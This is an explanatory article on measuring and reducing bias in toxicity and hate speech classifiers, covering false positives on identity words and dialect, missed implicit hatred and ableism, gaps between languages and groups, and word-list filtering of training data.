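Borkan and colleagues wanted measures that don't depend on a threshold, so they started from the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means every toxic text scores higher than every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. They calculated the AUC in three ways for each group, calling all texts outside the group the "background".

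| Measure | Toxic texts | Harmless texts | A low value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | About the group | About the group | The classifier can't tell toxic from harmless texts about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Background | About the group | False positives for the group |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | About the group | Background | Missed toxic texts about the group |

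Suppose a classifier gives these invented scores to eight comments:

| | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Comments about gay people | 0.50, 0.65 | 0.80, 0.90 |
| Other comments | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.70 |

Both toxic comments about gay people score higher than both harmless ones, so the subgroup AUC is 1. The BNSP AUC is also 1. The BPSN AUC is based on comparing the toxic comments that don't mention gay people (0.60 and 0.70) with the harmless ones that do (0.50 and 0.65). Three of the four pairs are in the right order, which gives 0.75. A threshold of 0.55 would sort the other comments perfectly but flag one of the two harmless comments about gay people, an error that the subgroup AUC doesn't reveal.

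The first version of Perspective had this problem. Borkan and colleagues tested it on 77,000 sentences, which they made by inserting 50 identity words into templates such as "I am ..." and "I hate all ...". For "homosexual", the subgroup AUC was 0.98 but the BPSN AUC was 0.43, so a harmless sentence with this word scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. By the sixth version, the BPSN AUC had risen to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay".

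AUC can still miss a shift in scores that is too small to put harmless texts above toxic ones. Borkan and colleagues detect such shifts with the average equality gap, which for harmless texts is one half minus the probability that a background text outscores a text about the group. A value of 0 means no consistent shift, and 0.5 means that texts about the group always score higher. For "gay" the gap was 0.48 in the first version and 0.47 in the improved sixth version, where a harmless sentence with "gay" still outscored a harmless background sentence about 97% of the time. Jigsaw had lowered the scores of most of these sentences below those of toxic sentences, but not to the level of other harmless sentences, so a site with a low threshold would still flag them first. The equality gap can also miss a difference between groups, because it stays near zero when a group's scores have the same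 average as everyone else's but vary more.

A classifier is calibrated by group if its scores match observed frequencies within each group, not just overall. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a small language model, DistilBERT, on 160,000 comments from Civil Comments and tested it on 20,000 others. The average calibration error was 1.3% overall, but 8.7% for comments that mention white people and 14.4% for those that mention Jewish people. The 14.4% figure is uncertain because it comes from 83 comments divided into as many as 15 score ranges. Even a perfectly calibrated model would show an error of several percentage points on so few comments.

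Calibration also gives little information about false positives. In Civil Comments, 28% of comments mentioning homosexuality are toxic. A classifier that gave every comment in that group a score of 0.28 would be perfectly calibrated for the group but unable to separate the toxic comments from the rest.

Demographic parity requires the classifier to flag the same share of texts from each group. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap between two groups as the absolute difference between their shares. Calculating the gap doesn't require labeled texts, which is an advantage if the labels may be biased. But a classifier could meet demographic parity by flagging 10% of each group's texts, even if the flagged texts were all toxic in one group and all harmless in the other.

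Kher and colleagues applied this measure to 56 language models that had judged comments about two racial groups. The average gap was about 13 percentage points wider than the smallest, so the choice of model matters a great deal. The smallest gap isn't necessarily a good sign, though, because a model that flags nothing has a gap of zero.

### Why the measures conflict

Suppose two groups have 1,000 texts each, and a classifier has 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate for both. Toxic texts make up 10% of group A's texts and 30% of group B's.

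| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic texts | 100 | 300 |
| Toxic texts flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Harmless texts | 900 | 700 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 45 | 35 |
| Precision | 80 / 125 = 64% | 240 / 275 ≈ 87% |
| Share of all texts flagged | 12.5% | 27.5% |

The two groups have the same error rates, but more than a third of the flagged texts in group A are false alarms, compared with about an eighth in group B. The developer could lower group B's precision to 64%, to match group A's, by flagging more of group B's harmless texts. If recall stayed at 80%, the classifier would have to flag 135 of them, a false positive rate of 19%. The developer could instead reach demographic parity by flagging only 12.5% of group B's texts, but the classifier would then miss at least 175 of the 300 toxic ones.

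A better classifier would make these differences smaller, but only a perfect one would remove them. If r is recall, b the base rate and p precision, the false positive rate f is:

f = r · b / (1 − b) · (1 − p) / p

If two groups have the same recall and precision but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the classifier catches no toxic text or raises no false alarms. Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2016 in a study of programs that predict reoffending. In the same year, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores. Unless prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, a score can't meet three conditions at once: it is calibrated for both groups, its average for toxic texts is the same in both groups, and its average for harmless texts is the same in both groups.

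Developers therefore have to decide which kind of equality matters for their purpose. The false positive rate matters most to someone who has written a harmless comment, because it is the chance that the site will flag the comment. A moderator who reads flagged comments may care more about precision.

The same bias can have opposite effects on different sites. Dixon and colleagues imagine a classifier that gives high scores to any comment containing "gay". A site that deletes high-scoring comments would silence people who use the word. If a site's moderators instead read every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, those people's comments would appear sooner than everyone else's.

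All of this assumes the base rates are correct. If raters were too quick to call group B's texts toxic, part of the difference between 10% and 30% comes from labeling errors, and every measure that relies on the labels will be wrong too.

### Dialect, reclaimed slurs and counterspeech

Tests with identity words cover text about a group, so studies of dialect come closer to showing how classifiers treat text written by its members. Goyal and colleagues cite research that found Perspective more likely to give high toxicity scores to comments in African-American English than to other comments. They also cite a study in which a classifier trained on expert labels flagged tweets as sexist nearly twice as often when their language resembled that of Black users as when it resembled that of white users.

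The second result is a failure of demographic parity. It proves a false positive gap only if the two sets of tweets contained similar amounts of sexism, which nobody can tell from the share flagged. Still, Hartmann and colleagues note that researchers have found higher scores for African-American English in academic classifiers as well as in Perspective, so the problem doesn't come from one company's data. They add that outsiders can't determine its cause in Perspective because Jigsaw never documented who the raters were, what instructions they followed or which texts they read, and any of these could be responsible.

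Reclaimed slurs are insults that members of a group use among themselves in a friendly or defiant way. Studies in Hartmann and colleagues' review found that Perspective flags them too often. Goyal and colleagues cite a comparison in which Perspective was more likely to rate harmless tweets by drag queens as toxic than tweets by known white supremacists. This result combines two errors, because Perspective flags harmless tweets and can also miss white supremacists' tweets when they are politely worded.

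If a drag queen and a stranger send the same message containing a slur, a classifier that uses only the text has to give both the same score, so a better threshold can't solve the problem of reclaimed slurs. Hartmann and colleagues want future tools to consider the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation, and to report when this information is missing. They acknowledge that this would mean collecting more personal data about people who already face abuse.

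Counterspeech causes a similar difficulty, because someone who condemns hatred usually has to mention it. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, collected 1,984 tweets in which members of the US House of Representatives mentioned an identity group, and assumed that all were harmless. Perspective flagged 10.3% of them, including one in memory of "the millions of Jewish men, women, and children" murdered in the Holocaust and one that called for hearings on terrorism by white supremacists. It apparently flagged these tweets because their subjects were grim. The researchers didn't report how many of the representatives' other tweets Perspective would have flagged, so the study shows a high rate of false positives but not whether the rate is higher for tweets that mention an identity group.

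Language, as well as identity, can affect whether harmless text is flagged. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. A company that chose its threshold using English comments would probably flag too many German ones. It could correct this by setting a separate threshold for each language if it had labelled comments in each.

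### Language models that flag harmless comments

Language models learn about identity groups from far more text than a collection of Wikipedia comments, which might help them avoid these mistakes. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on comments that human raters had judged harmless. Larger models generally had lower false positive rates than smaller ones from the same family.

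The most detailed figures are for GPT-4o. When the researchers asked it whether each of 30,000 harmless news comments was toxic, it flagged 7.5% of them. It flagged 49% of the comments that contained an offensive word and 5.6% of the rest. Few comments contained such a word, so those without one still accounted for 70% of the false positives.

The form of the question had a large effect. When GPT-4o rated the same comments from 1 to 5, it gave 1.7% of them a 4 or 5 and 18% a 3 or higher. A claim that a language model is "over-sensitive" therefore means little unless it specifies the prompt and the threshold. Some of the human labels are also debatable. GPT-4 Turbo flagged "Just say no to knuckle dragging hunters in 2016", which was labeled harmless but is surely an insult to hunters.

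Wang and colleagues suspected that models associate certain topics with toxicity. They asked three models to imagine the writer and situation behind harmless comments, both those the models had wrongly flagged and those they had passed. Political themes were more prominent in the scenes imagined for the flagged comments, while racial themes differed much less between the two groups. The researchers note that this evidence is indirect, because a model's story about a comment may not reflect why the model judged it as it did.

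They then ran a more direct test on 5,000 harmless comments, putting a short introduction before each one, such as "In a discussion about politics, a Republican commented:". The table shows the share of these comments that each model flagged.

| Introduction | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something, someone | 0.60% | 0.98% | 5.56% |
| Workplace, a colleague | 0.74% | 1.34% | 5.02% |
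| Politics, a politician | 0.86% | 1.88% | 6.16% |
| Politics, a Democrat | 0.60% | 1.36% | 5.74% |
| Politics, a Republican | 0.76% | 2.14% | 6.62% |

Attributing a comment to a Republican more than doubled GPT-3.5's false positive rate, but led GPT-4 to wrongly flag eight more comments in 5,000. The topic can therefore change a verdict, though it rarely did in the stronger model. None of the introductions named a race, religion or sexual orientation, so this test doesn't show whether language models still wrongly flag sentences like "I am a gay man".

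All eleven models are now at least about two years old, and none of these studies reports false positive rates by group for a leading 2026 model. Applying the 2017 or 2019 figures to current language models would be a guess.

The old finding still holds for small classifiers. Surana's model had an AUC of 0.94 overall, but a BPSN AUC of between 0.76 and 0.83 for comments that mention Black, white, Muslim, or gay and lesbian people. Many developers filter training data with small classifiers because language models are too slow, so better chatbots haven't solved the problem.

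### Changing the training data

The obvious remedy is to add harmless examples to the training data. Dixon and colleagues took 4,620 passages containing the affected identity words from Wikipedia articles. They assumed the passages were harmless, and a check of 1,000 confirmed this for 99.5%. For each word and passage length, they added enough passages to bring the toxic share down to the average. As a control, they trained another classifier with 4,620 random passages added instead.

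The AUC on template sentences rose from 0.952 to 0.960 with the chosen passages but fell to 0.946 with the random ones, so the improvement came from the choice of passages, not just from having more data. The AUC on ordinary comments barely changed, falling from 0.960 to 0.959.

Jigsaw used this method for later versions of Perspective, which explains at least part of the improvement for "homosexual" and "gay". On real comments, however, Borkan and colleagues found that the improvement was mostly limited to short comments, for which Jigsaw had added the most examples. They found no improvement for comments about Black or Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no examples.

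Balancing can also increase false positives for everyone. Reichert and colleagues built a training set with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, both with and without identity mentions. The false positive rate of their best model rose from 3% to 11% for comments that mention an identity, and from 1% to 6% for the rest. The researchers count this as less bias because the ratio fell from three to less than two. But the gap grew from two percentage points to five, and people who mention their identity were worse off than before. (The published rates seem to be shares of all comments, not of harmless ones, since the model's AUC is too low for such small error rates. This makes little difference to the comparison.)

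The rebalanced model flagged 6.9% of the representatives' tweets, compared with 10.3% for Perspective. It made different mistakes, flagging good wishes for Ramadan and a tweet about the Transgender Day of Visibility. Its training data contained few comments about religion or sexuality, and most of the examples about identity concerned women or race.

Greco and colleagues tried the opposite approach and removed identity words from the training data. Of the 400 words that most raised the classifier's scores, ChatGPT identified 93 that refer to a protected characteristic. After the researchers deleted these words and retrained the classifier, the number fell to 40. F1 rose slightly, from 0.815 to 0.828. However, 19 of the 40 were new, so the classifier had partly replaced the old identity words with others.

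The study also counts influential words rather than false positives by group, so it doesn't show how much the gap shrank. A classifier that ignores the word "Catholics" may have trouble telling an attack on a religion from an insult to one person.

### Changing the training method

Surana compared ordinary training with two methods that leave the data unchanged. Reweighting gives more weight to examples from rare groups. With N examples in G groups, each example from a group of size n gets the weight N / (G · n), capped at 50. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) adjusts the weights during training. After each batch, it multiplies a group's weight by a number that grows with the group's loss, so the groups on which the model does worst count more and more.

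| | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall AUC | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| BPSN AUC, gay and lesbian people | 0.801 | 0.917 | 0.896 |
| BPSN AUC, white people | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| BNSP AUC, white people | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Calibration error, comments that mention no group | 1.0% | 2.5% | 11.8% |
| Additional calibration error, white people | 7.7 points | 23.2 points | 1.7 points |
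| Harmless comments mentioning white people with a score above 0.9 | 0.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% |

Both methods raised the BPSN AUC for all eight groups in the study, so harmless comments about a group were less likely to score higher than toxic comments about other things. But the BNSP AUC fell for every group with enough toxic comments to measure it, so toxic comments about those groups became harder to separate from harmless comments about other things.

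Reweighting made the scores more extreme. The average score of harmless comments mentioning white people fell from 0.21 to 0.13, but a minority got scores close to 1. The score of "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks" rose from 0.68 to 0.99. A site that deletes everything above 0.9 would remove about 19 of the roughly 183 harmless comments in this group after reweighting, but only one after ordinary training. Surana still considers reweighting the more defensible of the two methods. For a site with a high threshold, ordinary training might be better than either method, although the study doesn't compare them at equal recall.

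Group DRO nearly removed the difference in calibration between groups by making the scores unreliable for everyone. This may not be a fair test of the method, because Surana had to slow down the changes in weight, and comments that mention no group still had 83% of the total weight. The groups are also small. Only 129 test comments mention gay or lesbian people, so a handful of comments can cause a change of a few percentage points.

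Adjustments after training didn't help much either. Setting a separate threshold for each group reduced the difference in total error between comments mentioning white people and other comments only slightly, from 19.9 to 19.7 percentage points. For comments mentioning Muslims, it increased the difference from 9.3 to 11.2 points. When a classifier gives a few harmless comments the same very high scores as toxic ones, no threshold can separate the two.

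A classifier that abstains leaves its least certain decisions to a person. After ordinary training, abstaining on 30% of comments cut the error rate from 5.4% to 0.8%. Abstaining on 20% nearly eliminated the difference in error for comments mentioning Muslims, women or men. For comments mentioning white people, the difference was still 11 points even at 30%, because the classifier was confident in many of its mistakes and so did not pass them to a human reviewer. After training with Group DRO, abstention stopped working because the classifier's confidence no longer indicated whether it was right.

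Abstention may suit a newspaper that gets a few thousand comments a day, but a developer who filters a billion web pages can't have people read 300 million of them.

### Asking a language model for equal scores

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When to Invoke*, propose a method called FairToT for language models that developers can't retrain. It works in three steps:

1. The program replaces the group in a sentence with a blank, as in "... should not be allowed to live here", and inserts different groups in turn.
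2. The language model estimates the probability that each version is hateful. The program calculates how much the estimates vary between groups, and how much they vary for each group from one sentence to the next.
3. If a combined measure of this variation reaches 0.35, the program asks again. The new prompt tells the model to judge the sentence without regard to the group and to keep all the probabilities within 0.02 of each other.

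In Ren and colleagues' example, the first estimates are 0.88 for Black people, 0.69 for white people and 0.82 for immigrants. After the second prompt, they are 0.72, 0.71 and 0.73. By the published formula, though, the first estimates vary too little to trigger the second prompt. Their variance of about 0.006 adds only 0.013 to the combined measure, and the variation between sentences reported in the study would add at most about 0.12.

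With GPT-3.5 on one dataset, the reported improvement was a fall in the average variance between groups from about 0.12 to about 0.00007. But the second prompt also had the model add −0.01, 0 and +0.01 to its estimates in a repeating pattern, so that they wouldn't all be identical. The variance of those three numbers is 0.000067. The test therefore measured how well the model followed the instruction to give equal answers, which it did.

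Ren and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, and they evaluated FairToT only on examples of implicit hate, so the results don't show how it affects harmless text. Suppose a model gives "I am a gay man" a score of 0.80 and "I am a straight man" a score of 0.10. Lowering the first score to 0.10 would correct the error, but raising the second to 0.80 would look just as fair by this measure. A site with a threshold of 0.5 would then flag both sentences.

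## Harmful text that is missed

A classifier that treats insults and identity words as signs of harm will tend to miss harmful text that contains neither. For example, "You can tell from his surname why the till came up short" implies that a whole ethnic group steals, without naming the group or using an insult. Researchers call this implicit hatred, meaning text that attacks a group through stereotypes, irony or coded language and leaves the reader to infer the meaning.

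### Prejudice without rude words

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024 on four datasets, each with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. The hatred is mostly implicit in ToxiGen (partly written by a language model) and SBIC (taken from real posts), and mostly explicit in HateXplain and Civil Comments. The table shows each service's false negative rate.

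| Service | ToxiGen (implicit) | SBIC (implicit) | HateXplain (explicit) | Civil Comments (explicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 52% | 25% | 20% | 8% |
| Google | 36% | 22% | 4% | 2% |
| Microsoft | 64% | 42% | 10% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 54% | 53% | 9% | 26% |
| Perspective | 75% | 55% | 21% | 21% |

(The paper prints 33% for OpenAI on ToxiGen, but the accuracy and false positive rate beside it imply about 54%.)

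All five services missed more hateful text in both implicit datasets than in either explicit one. Google's low miss rates are misleading because its service also flagged between 39% and 77% of the harmless texts. On ToxiGen, Perspective flagged only 1% of harmless texts but missed many hateful ones. Its AUC there was 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught many of those.

To find the causes, Hartmann and colleagues read 1,086 of the missed texts and estimated how much each word had raised or lowered the score. They attributed between 19% and 28% of each service's misses to implicit hatred. In another 8% to 15%, the writer had described the target group in an unfamiliar way. Friendly words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" lowered scores and accounted for 4% to 9% of the misses. Spelling tricks accounted for at most 3%. The two readers thought 7% to 12% of the missed texts had been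 wrongly labelled hateful, and were unsure about a further 12% to 18%, so the actual false negative rates are probably somewhat lower than those in the table.

Telling a language model to reason before answering can make it miss more implied prejudice. *Something Just Like TRuST* tested four models with and without an instruction to think step by step. The instruction lowered recall for all four, from 85% to 71% for GPT-4o and from 83% to 67% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and raised precision by three points at most. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may reason better about such texts.

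Only 17 of 56 studies published between 2017 and 2025 fully addressed implicit hatred, according to a review that Vergani (2026) summarises in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?*

### Missing context, missing text and missing examples

A classifier that receives only a sentence can't tell whether it is harmful when that depends on whom it is addressed to. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2024) includes the question "Are you sure you're not just doing this for attention?" in a collection of comments aimed at disabled people. The question accuses someone who has just described a chronic illness of faking it, but it could be a fair question to a friend who has dyed his hair green.

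Human raters often can't tell whether a reply is hateful without the rest of the conversation. Tonneau and colleagues looked at tweets that their raters had labelled neutral but that classifiers scored as very hateful. Many were replies that may well have been hateful, but nobody could be sure without that context. When raters mark a hateful reply as harmless, a classifier that also passes it is counted as correct, so the measured false negative rate is too low.

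A classifier can miss harmful text because it doesn't receive the whole input. According to Hartmann and colleagues' review, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input (about 85 words of English), a limit that its published documentation doesn't mention. If someone writes three polite paragraphs about a planning dispute and then threatens the mosque's treasurer, the threat doesn't affect the score.

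Classifiers also learn less about groups that rarely appear in their training data. Disability is the least common broad target in the hand-labelled part of TRuST, with 412 texts out of about 11,500. About 125 of those 412 texts (30%) are toxic, compared with about 540 toxic texts about Black people. Hartmann and colleagues suspect a similar shortage for Latino and Asian people. In most of their tests, sentences with words for Latino people scored lower on average than the same sentences with words for white people. Lower scores make classifiers less likely to flag harmless comments, but also more likely to miss hateful ones.

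More labelled data doesn't necessarily improve detection. Across Tonneau and colleagues' twelve samples of tweets, performance was better where the targets covered by existing datasets resembled the targets of hatred on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76), and it did not correlate significantly with the number of labelled texts. Twelve data points can't establish a cause, but the result suggests that adding 50,000 examples of a well-covered kind of hatred may do little to help classifiers detect a neglected kind.

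### The same sentence about seven groups

If a classifier misses more hatred of women than of Muslims, the sentences about women may have been harder to classify. Template tests remove most of this difference in difficulty by putting different groups into the same sentence.

HateCheck, published in 2021, is the best-known collection of such tests. It has 3,728 short English cases, including threats, slurs, negation, disguised spelling and counterspeech. Its target groups are women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. In early tests, small trained classifiers made about twice as many errors on abuse of women as on abuse of the other groups.

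Wang and Song (*Same Sentence, Different Construct*, 2026) repeated the comparison in September 2026 with four language models from Chinese companies. All four did very well by the usual standard, with balanced accuracy between 0.953 and 0.966. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful cases and the share of harmless cases that a model classifies correctly.

The researchers then took the 421 templates that HateCheck fills in identically for all seven groups, of which 325 are hateful and 96 harmless. For each group g they calculated the excess error:

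Δ₉ = (1 / T) · Σₜ (eₜ₉ − average of eₜₕ over the other six groups h)

The subscript 9 stands for the group g, T is the number of templates, and eₜ₉ is 1 if the model gets template t wrong for that group and 0 otherwise. A template that the model misses only for women adds 1 to the sum for women. If the model also misses it for three other groups, the template adds 1 − 3/6, or 0.5.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Hateful templates whose verdict depended on the group | Excess misses for women, in percentage points (95% interval) | The same, with a definition in the prompt |
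|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 2.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | 1.5 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | not stated |

Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 hateful sentences about women, or about 10%, compared with an average of about 1.5% for the other groups. The only other clear excess was 2.9 points, for Hy4 on sentences about immigrants. Balanced accuracy did not predict the gap in miss rates between groups, since the least accurate model had the smallest gap and the most accurate had the second largest.

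The models also had to give a short reason for each verdict. Hy4's reasons treated "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech against a group. This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 missed for women but caught for some other group, and in 9 of 16 for DeepSeek. These counts may be slightly too high because they come from a keyword search in which one pattern for a "personal" remark matches "toward a woman" and has no equivalent for the other groups. A model's stated reason may also differ from what produced its verdict.

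Wang and Song tested whether identifying women as a protected group would reduce the gaps, by adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex, to the prompt. The gaps for Hy4 and DeepSeek shrank a little, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition did have a clear effect on results for immigrants, whom it doesn't mention. Hy4's excess for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and it let through 13 sentences it had previously caught, on the grounds that immigrants weren't on the list. Leaving a group out of a guard model's policy may therefore change its verdicts more than including one does.

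I would not read the whole 8.3 points as bias, however.

"Woman" is an everyday word for a person, whereas a writer who says "that trans person" has chosen to mention the identity. HateCheck labels "I really am just going to murder that woman" as hateful but "She should be killed" as not hateful, though it would be reasonable to classify both as threats against one individual. That reasoning does not apply to "Women are just so sickening", which Hy4 also failed to flag, because the sentence attacks women as a group.

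GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of HateCheck's harmless cases about Black people. Most of these errors involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups, and GLM's excess over other groups fell to 3.6 points when identical sentences were compared. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 cases that quote hatred to challenge it. All four models made the same mistake on 26 cases, almost ten times as many as expected by chance. Of these, 24 were abuse of individuals or unprotected targets, which the models labelled hateful but HateCheck does not.

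Having a person review the cases a model is unsure about wouldn't reliably help. MiniMax reported at least 90% confidence in 84% of its errors, and the models' reported confidence was no lower for errors on women than for other errors. The study is evidence that the old gap survives in some current models, but it doesn't cover the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

### From templates to real posts

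Failing a template test reveals a weakness in a classifier, but passing is weak evidence that it handles real text well, because templates are short and clear and their labels seldom depend on an earlier conversation. Template tests also don't show how common an error is, since a rare spelling trick can have as many test cases as an everyday insult. Classifiers did much better on purpose-written sentences from HateCheck than on Tonneau and colleagues' random tweets.

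To find out which kinds of hatred classifiers miss, Tonneau and colleagues took the best classifier for each of their twelve samples and counted a hateful tweet as missed if its score was outside the top 1%. They reported whether each target was more common among the missed tweets than among all hateful ones, but not a false negative rate for each target. Hatred of political groups was more common among the missed tweets in ten samples, and hatred based on gender in seven. Hatred based on religion was less common among them in ten samples, and hatred based on race in eight.

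Seven out of twelve is barely more than half, so this only weakly supports the gap that Wang and Song found. The result for politics is clearer, but it partly reflects a difference in definitions. The raters counted "Greens are vermin" as hateful, while many classifiers were trained on datasets in which political parties aren't a protected group.

Moderators would have to read many tweets to find the hateful ones that classifiers miss. If they read the highest-scoring 1% of tweets, they would find only 20% to 40% of the hateful tweets in most samples. If they read the top 10%, they would find 70% to 90%, though only 40% in Turkish. For English, 10% of a day's tweets was 5.1 million.

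Hartmann and colleagues published results by group for the commercial services, using a version of AUC calculated on texts about each group mixed with an equal number of texts from the whole dataset. The table shows some of the results on ToxiGen.

| Service | Women | Disabled people | Latino people | LGBTQ people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
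| Microsoft | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| OpenAI | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Perspective | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These classifiers miss comparatively little of the harmful text about women, which is hard to reconcile with the HateCheck results. But the HateCheck results come from different classifiers, and the sentences about each group differ too.

### Ableism

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that hatred of disabled people often goes undetected, yet disability is OpenAI's best group in the table. These findings are compatible because a service may rank hateful texts about disability above harmless ones and still give nearly all of them scores below the threshold. The paper doesn't give a false negative rate for each group, so the size of the problem is unclear. Alongside its 0.41, Google's service made a different error, flagging up to 99% of the harmless ToxiGen texts about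 some groups.

Phutane and colleagues collected 175 ableist comments and 25 harmless ones, and had 130 disabled people in the United States rate them for toxicity from 1 to 10. The ableist comments averaged 7.1, compared with 6.0 when 60 people without disabilities rated them. Three moderation services (Perspective, Microsoft's and OpenAI's) averaged between 3.3 and 4.0 after conversion to the same scale, and four language models from 2024 averaged between 5.3 (Gemini) and 6.9 (Llama 3.1).

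The large gap between the moderation services' average scores and the average human ratings is hard to interpret, because the scores express confidence and the ratings express severity. It is fairer to compare how the services and the people ranked the comments. The correlation with disabled people's ratings was 0.57 for OpenAI's service and 0.36 for Perspective. The human ratings were also likely to be high because the researchers found many of the comments by searching for posts that complained about ableism.

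Disabled raters gave the comment "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" a toxicity score of 9.7, while GPT-4 gave it 3.8. A compliment to a blind person on dressing well despite being unable to see got 8.4 from disabled raters and 2.6 from Gemini. The language models did much better on open abuse, so they seem to have underrated these comments because of the polite wording. When asked to rate ableism instead of toxicity, some models overcorrected. Disabled raters gave 1.3 to a comment explaining that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave it 6.6.

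A later study, *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026), is more favourable to the models. The researchers showed disabled people two sets of notes on ableist phrases in short stories, one by GPT-4o and one by other disabled people. The participants agreed with both equally but preferred GPT-4o's, which they found more consistent and easier to read. However, the researchers had kept only stories in which at least two-thirds of the pilot readers found ableism, so the study doesn't measure how often GPT-4o would overlook ableism in ordinary text.

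Disabled people don't all agree on what counts as ableist, either. A third of Smith and colleagues' participants objected to a sentence in which a blind woman feels "a sense of accomplishment" at the smell of fresh coffee. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) reports that leading language models' labels for ableist speech aimed at autistic people matched human raters' labels poorly, and notes that autistic people also differ considerably. Some of the model errors counted in these studies therefore reflect ordinary disagreement among people.

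### Ageism

There is very little evidence on how often classifiers miss ageism. HateCheck's definition of hate speech lists age first among the protected characteristics, but none of its seven groups is defined by age. Neither are any of Hartmann and colleagues' eight groups. Tonneau and colleagues recorded hatred based on age, but it was so rare that they combined it with disability, caste, occupation and social class under "other". None of these studies gives a false negative rate for ageism.

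*Of Hags and bitches. Ageist attitudes in 2016 presidential debate on twitter* (2016) looked for negative associations with old age, and its authors knew of no earlier attempt to detect ageism automatically. *Regex in a Time of Deep Learning* (2022) examines using search patterns that match particular wordings to find age discrimination in job advertisements. That task is narrower than recognising a stereotype in a novel or a chatbot's answer, so good results on it wouldn't tell a developer much about whether a classifier would catch the sentence on older colleagues and new software.

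Adding "pensioners" and "teenagers" to HateCheck's templates would take little work and would show whether current models miss open hatred of the old or the young. It wouldn't show whether they miss the more common expressions of age prejudice, which are less direct than "I can't stand pensioners."

### Gaps between languages

Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, according to a 2021 study cited in a review by Hartmann and colleagues. Almost any threshold would flag the English insult and miss the Hindi one, though a single example is not enough to estimate an error rate.

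Tonneau and colleagues found that the best hate speech classifier for each language had an average precision of 23% across five European languages and 9% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. Among the European languages, French reached 38%, but English, at 10%, did no better than Arabic. The share of hateful tweets, which affects average precision, also differed between languages. Within English, the results ranged from 9% for Kenya to 43% for India, where hateful tweets were several times more common.

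The multilingual language models in that study didn't close the gap. Aya 23, a model designed for many languages, had an average precision of 2% in Arabic, compared with 10% for Perspective. The researchers had the resources to run only small versions of the language models, all from 2024.

Results look better for French. GPT-4o-mini was 87% accurate on Delaval and colleagues' test comments, close to the rate at which two human raters agreed, about 90%. But GPT-4o-mini had also helped label the collection, and the team usually accepted its judgment that a comment was harmless without a human check, so toxic comments it missed could have been labeled harmless. A check of 500 comments found almost no such errors. Training a small multilingual model, Qwen3-4B, on the French comments raised its balanced accuracy by ten points, which suggests that examples from native speakers still help.

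French has far more training text than most languages, so this result may not hold for Hindi or Turkish. None of these studies tests a leading 2026 model on real posts in either language, and it is still unclear whether such models have closed the gap.

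## What filters remove from training data

A developer who uses a classifier to filter training data has to decide how much text to score at once and what to do with text that scores above the threshold. For example, a 40-sentence web page on the history of anti-Catholic riots might include one sentence quoting a pamphlet that calls Catholics vermin. A filter that scores each sentence separately would delete only that sentence, while a filter that scores whole pages would either keep the entire page, because the other 39 sentences are harmless, or delete all of it.

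Developers usually delete text that a filter flags, but they can also keep and label it, or have a language model rewrite it. Arnett and colleagues note that Google used Perspective to add toxicity markers to part of the training data for its PaLM 2 model.

### Word lists and blocked addresses

The best-documented filter is a list of banned words. Google researchers used one to build C4, a cleaned collection of English web pages from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. They deleted every page that contained any word from a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene, or otherwise bad words". The list, which includes the word "sex" as well as slurs, was originally made to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete, where wrongly blocking a word does little harm.

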